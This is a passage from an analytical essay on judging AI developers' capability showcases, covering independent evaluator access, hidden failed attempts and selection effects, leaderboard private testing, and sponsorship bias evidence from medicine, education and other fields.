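Outside testing helps only as far as the testers are free to do it properly. Kalkar and colleagues conclude that the leading developers still largely control what evaluators assess, who does the work, who pays and what the public sees. Outside evaluations usually happen because a developer has agreed to or commissioned them. Developers have limited evaluators' access to information about their models and have set very short deadlines. Apollo Research, which has experience testing AI models for deceptive behavior, reports in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that until recently outsiders often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release.

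The closest thing to a common standard is AEF-1, a list of minimum conditions for independent evaluation. The AI Evaluator Forum, whose founding members include the research organizations METR and RAND, issued it in 2025. As Adan and colleagues summarize it, evaluators must at least be able to ask the model open-ended questions, and should ideally have access to its internal workings. They also need enough computing power to explore, enough time to be thorough, and freedom to decide what to test, how to test it and how to present the results. The European AI Office has endorsed AEF-1's key provisions, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026).

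AEF-1 works well as a checklist for forecasters reading any report that describes itself as independent. Its one large gap, as Adan and colleagues point out, is that it assumes the evaluator already has enough access to be worth assessing. A developer could meet every condition for the evaluators it admits and still choose which evaluators to admit.

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators in their companies and give them access like that of employees. The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced AI models, had begun to receive such access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic also said that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. The team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR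 Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

A developer's right to redact is better than a right to block publication, but redaction can leave readers with a conclusion and not the evidence behind it. This happened in November, when Anthropic redacted much of METR's assessment of how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Readers then have to rely on METR's judgment, which at least isn't the developer's own.

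OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16, including METR and Apollo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September. Apollo Research had already warned, in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), that embedding might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on the developer's decisions. Apollo hoped to do such work itself, which gave it a reason to praise the idea and makes its doubts more credible.

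Several US states want laws that provide for outside evaluation by independent verification organizations, which are licensed bodies that check AI systems against set criteria. Kalkar and colleagues list the main measures. A California law of September 2026 lets the state designate such organizations but does not require developers to use them. From 2028, Illinois will require annual audits of large developers by auditors who are financially independent of them. A bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 would require assessments every six months.

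Kalkar and colleagues' own proposals address scoring and publication more directly. They would separate payment from evaluation by having a common fund pay the evaluators. Evaluators would record their plan before testing and explain any later change. They could also find the evidence insufficient, so a developer would gain nothing by withholding information. Companies could dispute a finding, but unresolved disputes would stay on the record.

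Little of this will help with showcases soon. The Illinois law and the federal bill cover catastrophic risks from the most powerful models, and METR's work at Anthropic is also a risk assessment. None of them would show whether a customer really moved its billing software in two weeks, or how many other customers tried to do the same.

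## Allowing for attempts that were not published

If a customer reports that agents moved its billing software in two weeks, a forecaster will want to know how many other customers tried. The number of attempts, n, is how many projects, runs or problems people tried for each one they publicized. A large n can invalidate a rate claim, which is about how often agents succeed, but it hardly matters to an existence claim, which is only that they have succeeded at least once.

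### How hidden attempts weaken a success

Suppose a system succeeds at each attempt with probability p, and the attempts are independent, so that the result of one does not affect the next. The chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n. If the developer publishes a showcase whenever at least one attempt succeeds, and otherwise publishes nothing, then

P(showcase) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A forecaster might start with a 20% belief that a system is reliable (p = 0.5) rather than unreliable (p = 0.05). If there was only one attempt, a reliable system had a 50% chance of producing a showcase and an unreliable one had a 5% chance. The likelihood ratio is 10, which raises the odds from 1:4 to 10:4, a probability of 71%. If there were 20 attempts, which the announcement might not reveal, a reliable system was almost certain to produce a showcase, but an unreliable one also had a 64% chance. The ratio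 is then about 1.56, and the probability rises to only 28%.

Usually the forecaster doesn't know n and has to spread some probability over several values. Suppose the weights are 0.2 on one attempt, 0.3 on five and 0.5 on 20. The chance of a showcase is then a weighted average for each system:

Reliable: 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.969 + 0.5 × 1.000 = 0.891

Unreliable: 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.226 + 0.5 × 0.642 = 0.399

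The ratio of these is about 2.23, and belief reaches 36%.

| Number of attempts | Chance of a showcase if reliable | Chance if unreliable | Likelihood ratio | Belief in reliability, from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 10 | 71% |
| 5 | 97% | 23% | 4.3 | 52% |
| 20 | nearly 100% | 64% | 1.56 | 28% |
| Unknown, weighted as above | 89% | 40% | 2.23 | 36% |

Showcases are more likely to appear when there have been many attempts, so seeing one should raise the forecaster's probability that n is 20 from 50% to about 72%. Averaging the three likelihood ratios instead ignores this update and gives about 4.1, which is far too high.

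The weights here are invented, and a real forecaster should base them on how much time and money an attempt takes. Someone can try a clever prompt a hundred times in an afternoon. It is much less likely that 19 other attempts failed for a rewrite on the scale of Bun's, which took $165,000 of usage at list price, although free usage makes repeated attempts cheaper for a developer's own staff than for anyone else.

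A forecaster can also discount too much. One who assumes 20 attempts when there was only one ends up at 28% instead of 71%. Hidden attempts matter much less when the task is so hard that an unreliable system would almost never succeed by luck. If its chance were one in a thousand per attempt, 20 attempts would give it only a 2% chance of producing a showcase. A reliable system would still be about 50 times as likely to produce one, which is enough to raise a 20% belief to 93%.

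The assumption of independence often fails. If 20 firms give the same model nearly the same job, a single missing ability may make every attempt fail. In the extreme case, the attempts all succeed or all fail, so they count as one attempt and the ratio is 10 again. If the attempts are equally likely to be linked in this way or independent, the ratio is about 2.2. So when attempts are similar, the formula overstates how much hidden failures weaken the evidence.

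Learning between attempts has the opposite effect. A team that improves its harness after each failure, or moves on to an easier project, becomes more likely to succeed each time. Suppose an unreliable system's chance of success starts at 5% and rises by five percentage points with each attempt. Five attempts will then produce a showcase 56% of the time instead of 23%, and the ratio falls from 4.3 to about 1.7. The improved harness may be better, and the showcase is fair evidence of what it can do, but it is much weaker evidence of what will happen to a customer who starts without that harness.

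### What silence should tell a reader

In principle, readers could learn about failures from what developers leave out, and economists have a theory of when this works. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, introduces it with an imagined share offering at which the firm's officers give "an impressive demonstration of its new technology". An investor then has to decide what to conclude about everything the officers didn't show.

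In 1981 Paul Milgrom and Sanford Grossman each argued that withholding information should reveal that it is bad. Suppose five developers have measured how often their agents finish a billing migration, and the rates are 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Buyers know that all five have a figure, and they can check any figure that is published. If nobody published, buyers would assume the average, 50%, so the developers at 70% and 90% do better by publishing. The remaining three average 30%, so the one at 50% publishes too. The last two average 20%, so the one at 30% also publishes. This process, which economists call unraveling, leaves only the worst developer silent, and buyers can work out its rate anyway.

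The argument holds only if buyers know that the seller has the information, the seller can prove it at no cost, and both sides interpret it the same way.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers still withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move a firm's share price without changing its future earnings. In his model, investors can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news. In the billing example, suppose each developer has only an even chance of having measured its rate. Developers at 10% and 30% can now stay silent and be mistaken for those with nothing to report. Buyers who reason correctly will expect a silent developer's rate to be about 41%, not much below the overall average of 50%, so the developer at 10% gains a great deal by staying silent.

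AI showcases are usually closer to Dye's case. Outsiders rarely know whether a developer tried its agents on a given project, so silence about that project should hardly change their minds. Standard tests that rivals have just reported are an exception, because a developer can run them easily and probably has. So Chan had reason to wonder about the four results missing from OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4o.

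People tend to infer too little from silence, even when it is informative. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple game in which a sender could disclose or withhold private information, and a receiver had to act without knowing what was withheld. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and on average their expectations were correct. Many receivers were not skeptical enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. People who read AI announcements get very little such feedback, because most failures are never made public. They should probably be more suspicious of a conspicuous gap in an announcement than feels natural.

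### When selected evidence can still inform

Developers usually do publish something from a showcase, but they pick their best example. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) tested how people handle this kind of selection. A sender saw pieces of evidence about a hidden quantity and chose which to show a receiver, who then guessed the quantity. The sender wanted a high guess and the receiver wanted an accurate one. Depending on the version of the game, the sender could show up to one piece or up to three, and had either just that many to choose from, 10 or 50.

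Senders showed more flattering evidence when they had more to choose from, and receivers trusted it less, as the theory predicts. But receivers still guessed too high in every version. A minority of senders were more honest than the theory predicts, holding back flattering evidence when it would have misled the receiver. Some developers may have similar scruples, which is a reason not to assume the worst about every showcase.

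The receivers in this experiment knew how much evidence the sender had. Farina and colleagues point out that real audiences often don't, so readers of AI announcements may well do worse than the receivers did. The experiment also suggests that forcing senders to disclose a fixed number of items does little if they have a large pool, because they already disclose that many. If a regulator made every developer publish three customer stories, a developer with 50 customers could easily find three good ones.

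Selection does not always destroy information, however. In *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2018) compared a random set of measurements with the highest ones from a larger set, assuming that the reader knows how large that set was. Which measurements are more informative depends on how luck is distributed. If luck follows a normal distribution, the selected ones are, because the best results tend to bunch together.

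For example, suppose luck adds a normally distributed error to a system's test score, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of 20 scores will be about 19 points too high on average, but the standard deviation of that error is only about 5 points. A reader who knows there were 20 scores can subtract 19 points and get a better estimate than a single random score would give. Selection makes the evidence worse under some other distributions, such as the exponential, where bad luck has a firm limit but good luck has none.

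A bare report of success lacks this advantage, because the best of 20 pass-or-fail attempts is usually a pass, even for the unreliable system in the earlier calculation. A developer that wants outsiders to learn from its best attempt should therefore publish the number of attempts, n, and a graded result, such as the share of hidden tests passed.

According to Di Tillio and colleagues, uncertainty about the number of attempts tends to hurt the reader, although selected evidence can still be better than random evidence. Making the right correction may be harder in practice than in theory. *Persuasion Bias in Science* reports a laboratory experiment based on an earlier version of their model. People playing the researcher selected evidence much as predicted, but those playing the evaluator departed significantly from the theory, and the researcher players always benefited from being able to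 manipulate the sample.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Public rankings of AI models show how selection works when a developer chooses which of many versions of a model to publish. On Chatbot Arena, a widely followed ranking, users submit a request and vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The site converts the votes into a score for each model.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some developers privately tested several versions of a model on the site and then published the score of only one. The team identified 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released its Llama 4 models. Including a separate ranking for tasks involving images, Meta's total was 43. The team could not see the private scores, so these counts are evidence that developers could choose which score to publish,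 but they do not show how much that choice raised any published score.

To estimate the gain, the team submitted two identical copies of one of its own models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replies that the margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlap, so the difference is statistical noise. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because picking the higher of two noisy scores inflates the result. If those margins are the usual 95% ones, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high on average.

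The larger figures in the dispute are less convincing. Singh and colleagues simulated the benefit of private testing, but put it at about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena objected that the simulated gain depends on the spread of scores, which the team had chosen arbitrarily. LMArena itself estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink as more votes came in. The estimates of 11 and 22 points are compatible, because more votes mean less noise to select from.

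Some of the gain from private testing is real. When Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model, they scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models ranked between them. LMArena argues that a ranking should help developers find their best model, which seems reasonable if customers get the version that won. But Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one customers could use. If the versions differed, the score would be sound evidence only about the one customers couldn't get.

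The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues describe an unstated policy that helped a few large developers. LMArena says it published its rules in March 2024 and lets any developer test as many versions as the site can handle. Both sides have a stake in the dispute. The paper acknowledges that many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models in the ranking, and LMArena was defending its own product.

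Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every submitted score and to limit private testing, for instance to three versions at a time per developer. The site instead promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes. Fresh votes correct well for luck because nobody used them to choose the model. But the mark doesn't show how many versions the developer tested or how the others did. Forecasters can likewise ask for a fresh run of a showcase's winning setup, which removes the luck but leaves the task just as favorable as before.

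### Which benchmarks developers highlight

Developers also choose which tests to mention. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) collected every benchmark that 11 major developers named in their announcements of 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% were named for only one model. The most common, a set of mathematics competition problems called AIME 2025, appeared in less than half of the announcements. The developers had created or helped create 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' results.

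This variety does not prove that developers were hiding bad results. A benchmark for image models is no use for a coding model, and new benchmarks appear often. Baack and colleagues also left out model cards, the more technical documents that accompany many releases, so some of the missing scores may be public. Still, most announcements omit most benchmarks, so an audience can't learn much from the absence of any one of them.

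Selective reporting alone can make an ordinary model look impressive. Suppose a new model is exactly as good as its main rival, and each is equally likely to come out ahead on any given benchmark. If the developer runs 20 benchmarks, the new model will lead on about 10 of them, and a chart of only those 10 will show it ahead on every one. Forecasters should therefore give more weight to the benchmarks that the developer highlighted for its previous model, because it chose them before it knew how the new model would do.

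### Ways to find out how many attempts there were

The most reliable way to know n is for the developer to register a demonstration before starting work, as drug researchers register trials before enrolling patients. The developer would post a dated public entry that gives the task, the model, the harness, the human help, the budget, the number of attempts and the rule for success. The developer would also commit to a date for publishing the result, good or bad.

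An entry for the billing example might describe a plan for agents to move three firms' billing systems to a new language, with at most two attempts per firm and $50,000 of usage per attempt. The developer will draw the firms at random from 12 volunteers. A move counts as a success if the new system passes all the old tests and the firm then uses it for 30 days. The developer will publish all results by June 30.

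Registration works partly by making a developer's silence informative again. Once an entry is public, readers know that the developer should have a result by the stated date. If none appears, the developer can no longer pass for one that never tried, and readers can infer that the result was unfavorable, as Grossman and Milgrom expected.

Developers may benefit as well. In one case that Di Tillio and colleagues analyze, readers know how many attempts a researcher can afford and fully correct for them. The extra attempts then cost the researcher money without making the result more convincing, so the researcher would be better off making a binding promise not to run them. By the same logic, a developer whose system succeeded on the first attempt should welcome a way to prove it.

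A developer can get around registration by rehearsing in private and registering only what it already knows will work. Random selection reduces this problem, as does letting an outsider choose the task after the developer has registered the model and harness. Registration also suits exploratory projects badly. Carlini could hardly have stated in advance what his compiler would do, since he wanted to find the limit of what the model could manage. Di Tillio and colleagues show that banning selection can even backfire, because researchers may collect less evidence if they can't choose what to report.

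Full logs are the next best thing. They should include failed and abandoned runs, with dates, model versions and costs. They can change what a success implies. In the earlier example, if a log showed exactly one success in 20 attempts, the evidence would favor the unreliable system by about 20,000 to 1. But logs usually cover only the project the developer chose to publish. FastRender's public history, for example, can't show how many other long runs Cursor started.

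Spending totals can help fill that gap. If the developer gave the billing firm $500,000 of free usage and spent $10 million on such gifts that year, it could have funded 20 projects of that size. This is only a rough ceiling, since the other projects may have been larger or had nothing to do with billing. For work by a developer's own staff, total tokens used is a better measure than dollars, because the staff may not pay for usage.

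It also helps to ask how many customers received free usage for similar projects, how many of those projects finished, how many times the team started this one, and what it would have published if the agents had failed. These questions are harder to answer vaguely than "Did you try this before?" A developer can plausibly say that it never ran a particular benchmark, but it should know roughly how many customers it supported, so a refusal to answer is more suspicious than ordinary silence. The refusal may still have an innocent explanation, such as a confidentiality agreement with the other customers.

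If a developer refuses to answer, the weights in the earlier example might reasonably change to 0.05 on one attempt, 0.25 on five and 0.7 on 20. Belief in reliability would then fall from 36% to 32%. Good evidence of only one attempt would raise it to 71%, so the question is worth asking even if most developers decline to answer.

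## How much sponsorship moves results in medicine and education

The probabilities in the examples so far were invented. Medicine and education have measured figures, because researchers there can often compare a sponsor's findings about a product with other people's findings about the same product. The difference between the two is the sponsorship effect. Estimates vary a good deal, partly because some comparisons are much fairer than others.

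### The Cochrane review and later work

The best-known estimate comes from *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, an international organization that reviews medical evidence. It covers 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to show that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. If half of the studies with other funding showed that the product worked, about 64% of sponsored studies would.

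The reviewers looked for an explanation in the usual signs of a badly run trial, such as faulty randomization, patient dropout and outcomes missing from the report. Sponsored studies did not differ from the others on any of these. They did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. So a forecaster can't rule out sponsorship bias just by checking that a study's methods were sound.

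The review found that conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies than in other studies (a ratio of 0.83). Readers can check for this warning sign themselves. The same check is useful for AI showcases, since headlines have sometimes gone well beyond the engineers' own account, as they did with Cursor's browser.

The 1.27 is a poor basis for a discount, however. It describes how often studies were favorable, not how much they exaggerated. Nineteen of the papers reported effect sizes, but in ways too different for the reviewers to combine. The ratio also compares studies of different products. If companies mostly pay to test their best drugs, and test them against weak competitors, sponsored studies will be more favorable even if they are all accurate. Oostrom found signs of both practices in psychiatric research.

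Cochrane's current review dates from 2017, and its search for papers ended in 2015. Later researchers have made fairer comparisons by matching trials that address the same medical question. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) combined eight such investigations, covering 2,725 trials, and found no statistically significant overall link between commercial funding and the size of the reported benefit. In the investigations that considered only whether a company paid, funding made no significant difference. Others considered whether the company was in a position to influence the trial, and in these, trials at high risk of influence exaggerated benefits by 12% on average.

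This matches the two FrontierMath tests, where control over scoring and publication mattered more than who paid. The team planned the comparison of the two groups before seeing the results, which makes the finding more credible, though they still want others to confirm it.

The 12% is easy to misread because it applies to odds ratios, which means that sponsorship of this kind exaggerates small benefits proportionally more than large ones. Suppose disinterested trials find that a drug cuts the odds of a relapse by 20%, to 0.80 of what they were. Trials that exaggerate by 12% would put the figure at 0.80 × 0.88, or about 0.70, which is a cut of about 30%. The benefit would then look one and a half times as large as it is. If the drug really halves the odds, the same distortion only turns a cut of 50% into one of 56%.

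A larger project may soon settle whether payment alone matters. Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues, in *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, describe a database of 4,936 trials. A preliminary analysis of about a fifth of them found that commercially funded trials exaggerated benefits by 10%, which fits poorly with the earlier finding that payment made no difference. Ties can also be hard to trace, since 35% of the trials in the database did not report their funders.

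A sponsor's name does not show that a particular result is wrong, but there is good evidence that companies leave disappointing trials unpublished, which is at least one mechanism for funding bias. Despite this evidence, Roig-Loscertales (2026), in *Is there a funding bias in biomedical research?*, disputes that the bias exists, arguing that nobody has identified a clear mechanism and that researchers should stop treating private funding as a kind of original sin.

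### The same drugs under different sponsors

Most of that evidence comes from Oostrom, who compared trials with and without the manufacturer's involvement that tested the same psychiatric drug against the same rival drug or placebo.

Effexor, an antidepressant that Wyeth introduced in 1993, illustrates the method. Wyeth was the only funder of 14 trials that compared Effexor with Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor was more effective in 12 of them. It was more effective in only one of the three trials with other funding. With so few trials in the second group, the difference could be luck. If funding made no difference, Wyeth's trials would still favor Effexor by at least this much about 12% of the time.

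The full study is much stronger because it covers 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, all randomized and double-blind. It includes a comparison of the antidepressant paroxetine with a placebo. In trials where the manufacturer was involved, 47% of patients on paroxetine responded to treatment, compared with 31% of those on the placebo, a difference of 16 percentage points. In the other trials, the figures were 25% and 23%, a difference of 2 points.

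Across all the drugs, a manufacturer's involvement added 0.17 standard deviations to a drug's measured advantage over the placebo or the least effective treatment in its trial. The average advantage was 0.35, so Oostrom describes sponsored drugs as appearing 49% more effective. Sponsored drugs were also 28 percentage points more likely to be the best treatment in their trial, where the average likelihood was 39%.

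The effect varies a lot around these averages. Sponsorship favored the drug in 31 of the 42 combinations of treatments that Oostrom compared directly. The effect falls from 0.17 to 0.10 if larger trials get more weight, and for antipsychotics alone it is too small to distinguish from chance. BPS's *Seeing through the double blind* describes a similar gap for donepezil, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, so the effect is not limited to psychiatric drugs.

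The gap also depends on who else is doing the testing. The effect was 39% when Oostrom compared manufacturers' trials with trials that no company had sponsored, and 83% when every trial had a company sponsor, so that rival firms' results were often compared with each other. This makes sense because each company has a reason to favor its own drug. By the same logic, two AI developers' accounts of how their models compare should differ from each other more than either differs from a neutral test.

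Oostrom's explanation, selective publication, depends on how many trials are missing. She looked at 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010 and found results for only 23% of them, which suggests that researchers run about four trials for each one whose results become available. She then estimated how far the sponsorship effect would shrink under three assumptions:

- Adding only the unpublished trials she had managed to find reduces it by 20%.
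- If each of those stands for four unpublished trials, the reduction is about 50%.
- If every trial in the sample, published or not, is one of four, and the missing ones resemble the unpublished ones she found, the reduction is about 90%.

All three estimates have large margins of error, but they suggest that as few as four attempts per visible result could explain most of a 49% exaggeration.

The design differences Oostrom could observe, such as dosage, trial length and patient age, explain only about 4% of the sponsorship effect, but the margin of error runs up to 45% and her data can't capture everything. In one case she mentions, independent researchers had concluded that St. John's wort, an herbal remedy, helped with mild to moderate depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, then ran a trial and concluded that the herb did not work for major depression. Critics pointed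 out that Pfizer's patients were seriously depressed and that even the herb's advocates did not expect it to help them, so both findings could be correct. An AI developer can similarly test a rival's model on the kind of task it handles worst.

Registering trials in advance seems to reduce the sponsorship effect a great deal. Leading medical journals began to require it in 2005, and the effect fell from 0.22 standard deviations before then to about 0.07 afterwards. Among registered trials it was close to zero, although that estimate is uncertain because only 12% of the sample was registered. A 2007 US law also required researchers to report results, and attitudes to openness were changing, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

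### Education, and who writes the test

Schools in the United States buy many programs based on research by the people who sell them. In *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies*, Wolf, Morrison and colleagues (2020) analyzed studies from the What Works Clearinghouse, a federal collection of research that has passed a quality review. After adjusting for other differences between studies, they found that effects for the same program were 1.7 times as large in studies its developer conducted or funded as in independent studies.

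That ratio probably rests on a small number of programs. According to the Hechinger Report's 2019 coverage, a draft of the work included 73 developers' studies and 96 independent ones, but only 18 programs had both kinds. In the draft, the gap for those 18 was 80%. Wilson, Marryat and Thompson likewise report that parenting programs had much smaller effects on children in independent studies than in those that involved the program's developer.

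Wolf thinks most of this happens without fraud. She told The Hechinger Report that developers believe in their products and want a study that shows the products at their best. She suspects that if a trial goes badly, they are more likely to call it a pilot and file it away. They may also exclude some pupils after the study has begun. A reading specialist described a study that left struggling pupils who did not finish the program out of its results but kept equally weak readers in the control group. An AI showcase has the same flaw if it counts only the customers who completed their projects.

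The choice of test matters at least as much as who runs the study. Cheung and Slavin examined 645 studies of reading, mathematics and science programs. According to the summary in Best Evidence's *Methodological Features and Effect Sizes*, effects were roughly twice as large on tests the experimenters had made as on independent ones, in small trials as in large ones, and in published articles as in unpublished reports.

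A home-made test can favor a program without being rigged, because it may cover material that the program taught and the control group never studied. Slavin and Madden found much larger effects on such measures than on other measures in every comparison they made, and they recommend that reviewers exclude them or report them separately. Their reasoning applies to any AI benchmark that a developer has written around the strengths of its own product. The score may be accurate, but customers want to know how the product will perform on their own work, just as a school wants to know how its pupils will do on the reading test they all take in the spring.

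Education also offers an example of separating the roles. In the United Kingdom, the Education Endowment Foundation's *Do EEF trials meet the new ‘gold standard’?* explains that the foundation appoints evaluators by competitive tender, publishes a plan for every trial and publishes the findings whatever they are. Two evaluations did not go ahead because the program's developer refused independent evaluation. If developers who expect poor results are more likely to refuse, even independent results may come from a favorable selection of programs.

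### The first places to try something

A showcase can also mislead when the measurements are excellent and nobody has hidden anything. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) studied Opower's energy-saving program, which mailed households reports comparing their energy use with their neighbors' and suggesting ways to save. By early 2013, 58 electric utilities had tested the program in 111 randomized trials covering 8.6 million households. Electricity meters recorded the outcome, so there was little room for generous scoring.

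The reports cut electricity use by about 1.7% in the first ten trials, which were spread across the country and included more than 500,000 households. In the next 101 trials, the average saving was only 1.26%.

Allcott also used two methods to predict the later savings, adjusting the early results for known differences between the households, such as their heating and how their energy use compared with their neighbors'. The adjusted predictions were still 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points too high, or a third to a half more than the actual savings. In a national program, that error would overstate the first year's electricity savings by $560 million to $920 million. One method did worse than making no adjustment, because the later sites had more homes with electric heating, which was associated with larger savings in the early trials.

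The early sites were favorable for ordinary reasons. Utilities in wealthier and more environmentally minded areas were more eager to adopt the program, and their customers responded to it more. Many utilities began with their heaviest users, who had the most energy use to cut, and later extended the program to others. Investor-owned utilities tended to join late and saw smaller savings. Allcott considers all of this sensible. A company with limited capacity should start where its product will do the most good, and OpenAI's deployment company plans to do the same.

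The original demonstration of the idea was even more misleading. Researchers hung neighbor comparisons on the doors of about 300 homes in a wealthy California suburb and found savings three to six times as large as those in the first ten Opower trials. Most AI showcases are more like that study than the first ten trials, because they involve a single site, a very engaged team and a lot of attention from the people who had the idea.

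Skill can have the same effect as location. Allcott describes two large trials in the 1990s of an operation to clear the main artery in the neck. The trials accepted only hospitals and surgeons with experience in the procedure and low death rates. The operation did well, and its use nearly doubled. Later research found significantly higher death rates at hospitals outside the trials, and some of their patients might have been better off with drugs. Similarly, someone who reads that Carlini's agents wrote a compiler and tries to do the same without his skill at designing tests may get worse results.

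Selection can also reduce the gains that early adopters see. Allcott points out that organizations willing to experiment may already have other good programs, which leaves less for a new one to improve. A software firm with excellent tools and fast engineers might likewise gain less from AI agents than an ordinary firm would. In Opower's case, the influences that increased early gains were stronger, but first adopters may not always gain the most.

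### Bias or better delivery

The developer of a program may get better results than an outsider because it reports them more favorably, or because it runs the program better. Criminologists have argued about this for years, since trials of crime-prevention programs also tend to find larger benefits when the program's developer is involved. *Testing for Analysts' Bias in Crime Prevention Experiments* (Sherman and Strang, 2009) describes Eisner's account of the two explanations. On the "high fidelity" view, developers make sure that people carry out the program correctly. On the "cynical" view, developers' financial or ideological interest in success affects how they analyze the data. Eisner suspected that bias was often to blame.

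Sherman and Strang replied that Eisner was looking for bias on only one side. An independent evaluator may also want a particular answer, if only because a negative finding attracts more attention. They cite a 1970s experiment with police patrols in Kansas City. Extra patrols were associated with substantially fewer robberies, but with only 15 patrol areas the difference was not statistically significant. The evaluators' conclusion that patrols made no difference was famous for almost two decades, until a trial with 110 locations found the opposite. Sherman helped run that later trial, so he has a stake in the argument, but the mistake he describes is real. People make it with AI when they try a model a few times, fail, and announce that it can't do the task.

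Their main counterexample is less convincing. Sherman and Strang had designed or directed 12 randomized trials of restorative justice, in which offenders and victims meet to discuss the crime. Independent evaluators analyzed eight of these and found more benefit than the developers had found in the other four. But the paper also reports that Sherman saw a draft of the independent evaluation of the seven British trials and objected that it counted whether people had reoffended, not how often. The evaluators added the analysis he recommended, and it showed 27% fewer reconvictions. His advice may well have been right, but a developer had still helped choose the measure that made the program look successful, which is one of the things Eisner worried about.

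The same history shows that these roles can blur. In Australia, Sherman told police he was the independent evaluator while he and Strang were training them to run the experiment and pressing them to keep referring cases. He and Strang say almost none of this had ever appeared in a written report. Someone reading only the published papers could not have worked out which role they were playing.

The two explanations are easier to tell apart when delivery stays the same. In a double-blind trial, a pill works the same way whoever paid for it, so better delivery can explain little of Oostrom's result, although she can't rule out differences in how closely staff monitored the patients. Selective publication fits her evidence much better. Delivery also can't explain a gap between two tests taken by the same pupils after the same lessons. Wolf and colleagues found that the programs developers chose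 to evaluate were not simply more effective ones. This removes another innocent explanation for the gap in education, but better delivery remains possible.

There is also good evidence that delivery affects results. In the Nairobi clinics, the AI tool's effect grew once managers encouraged its use. Independent physicians did the rating, so generous scoring by the developer would not explain the increase. Sherman and Strang add that developers may seek out partners they can tell will do the work well, in which case the partners deserve part of the credit.

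An AI developer could settle the question for its own product with a fairly simple experiment. Suppose 20 firms want agents to move their billing software. The developer sends engineers to ten of them, chosen at random, and the other ten work alone. Outsiders then score all 20 projects without knowing which firms had help, and the developer scores them too. If the firms with engineers do better on the outsiders' scores, the help improved their results. If the developer also scores the same projects higher than the outsiders do, as it easily could, it is marking generously.

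The answer matters because the two explanations call for different discounts. If the developer's results are better because of biased scoring or reporting, the system never performed quite as well as reported, and every claim based on those results should be discounted, including a claim about how often the system succeeds with expert help. If they are better because the developer's engineers are skilled, the performance was real. The existence claim then deserves nearly full credit, as does a rate claim that specifies the same help. Only the field claim needs a large discount, which should be smaller for a customer who can hire similar engineers.

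Better delivery also means that an independent test can be too pessimistic. An outsider who is bad at elicitation (getting a model's best performance) will report a lower score than the model can achieve. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, improved in a better harness. Exaggeration therefore doesn't explain the whole gap between a developer's figure and an independent one, and this applies to AI benchmark scores too.

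### How far the ratios transfer to AI

The table shows these findings in a common form. The last column shows how much smaller the less favorable result is, as a share of the more favorable one.

| Comparison | How many times as large | Share that disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Same drug, with and without its manufacturer's involvement (Oostrom) | About 1.5 | A third to a half |
| Same education program, developer's study and independent study (Wolf and colleagues) | 1.7 | 41% |
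| Education programs, experimenters' own tests and independent tests (Best Evidence) | About 2 | About half |
| Energy reports, first ten trials and next 101 (Allcott) | About 1.3 | About a quarter |
| Energy reports, original demonstration and first ten trials (Allcott) | 3 to 6 | 67% to 83% |

The first row is a range because Oostrom's figure can be read in two ways. Dividing a sponsored result by 1.49 removes a third of it. Oostrom says that removing the sponsorship effect would cut a sponsored drug's lead by about half, since the effect is 0.17 and the average lead is 0.35.

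Multiplying the rows together would count some of the same exaggeration more than once, because program developers often use their own tests and small early trials often take place at favorable sites. The first four ratios multiply to more than six, and none of this research supports a typical exaggeration that large.

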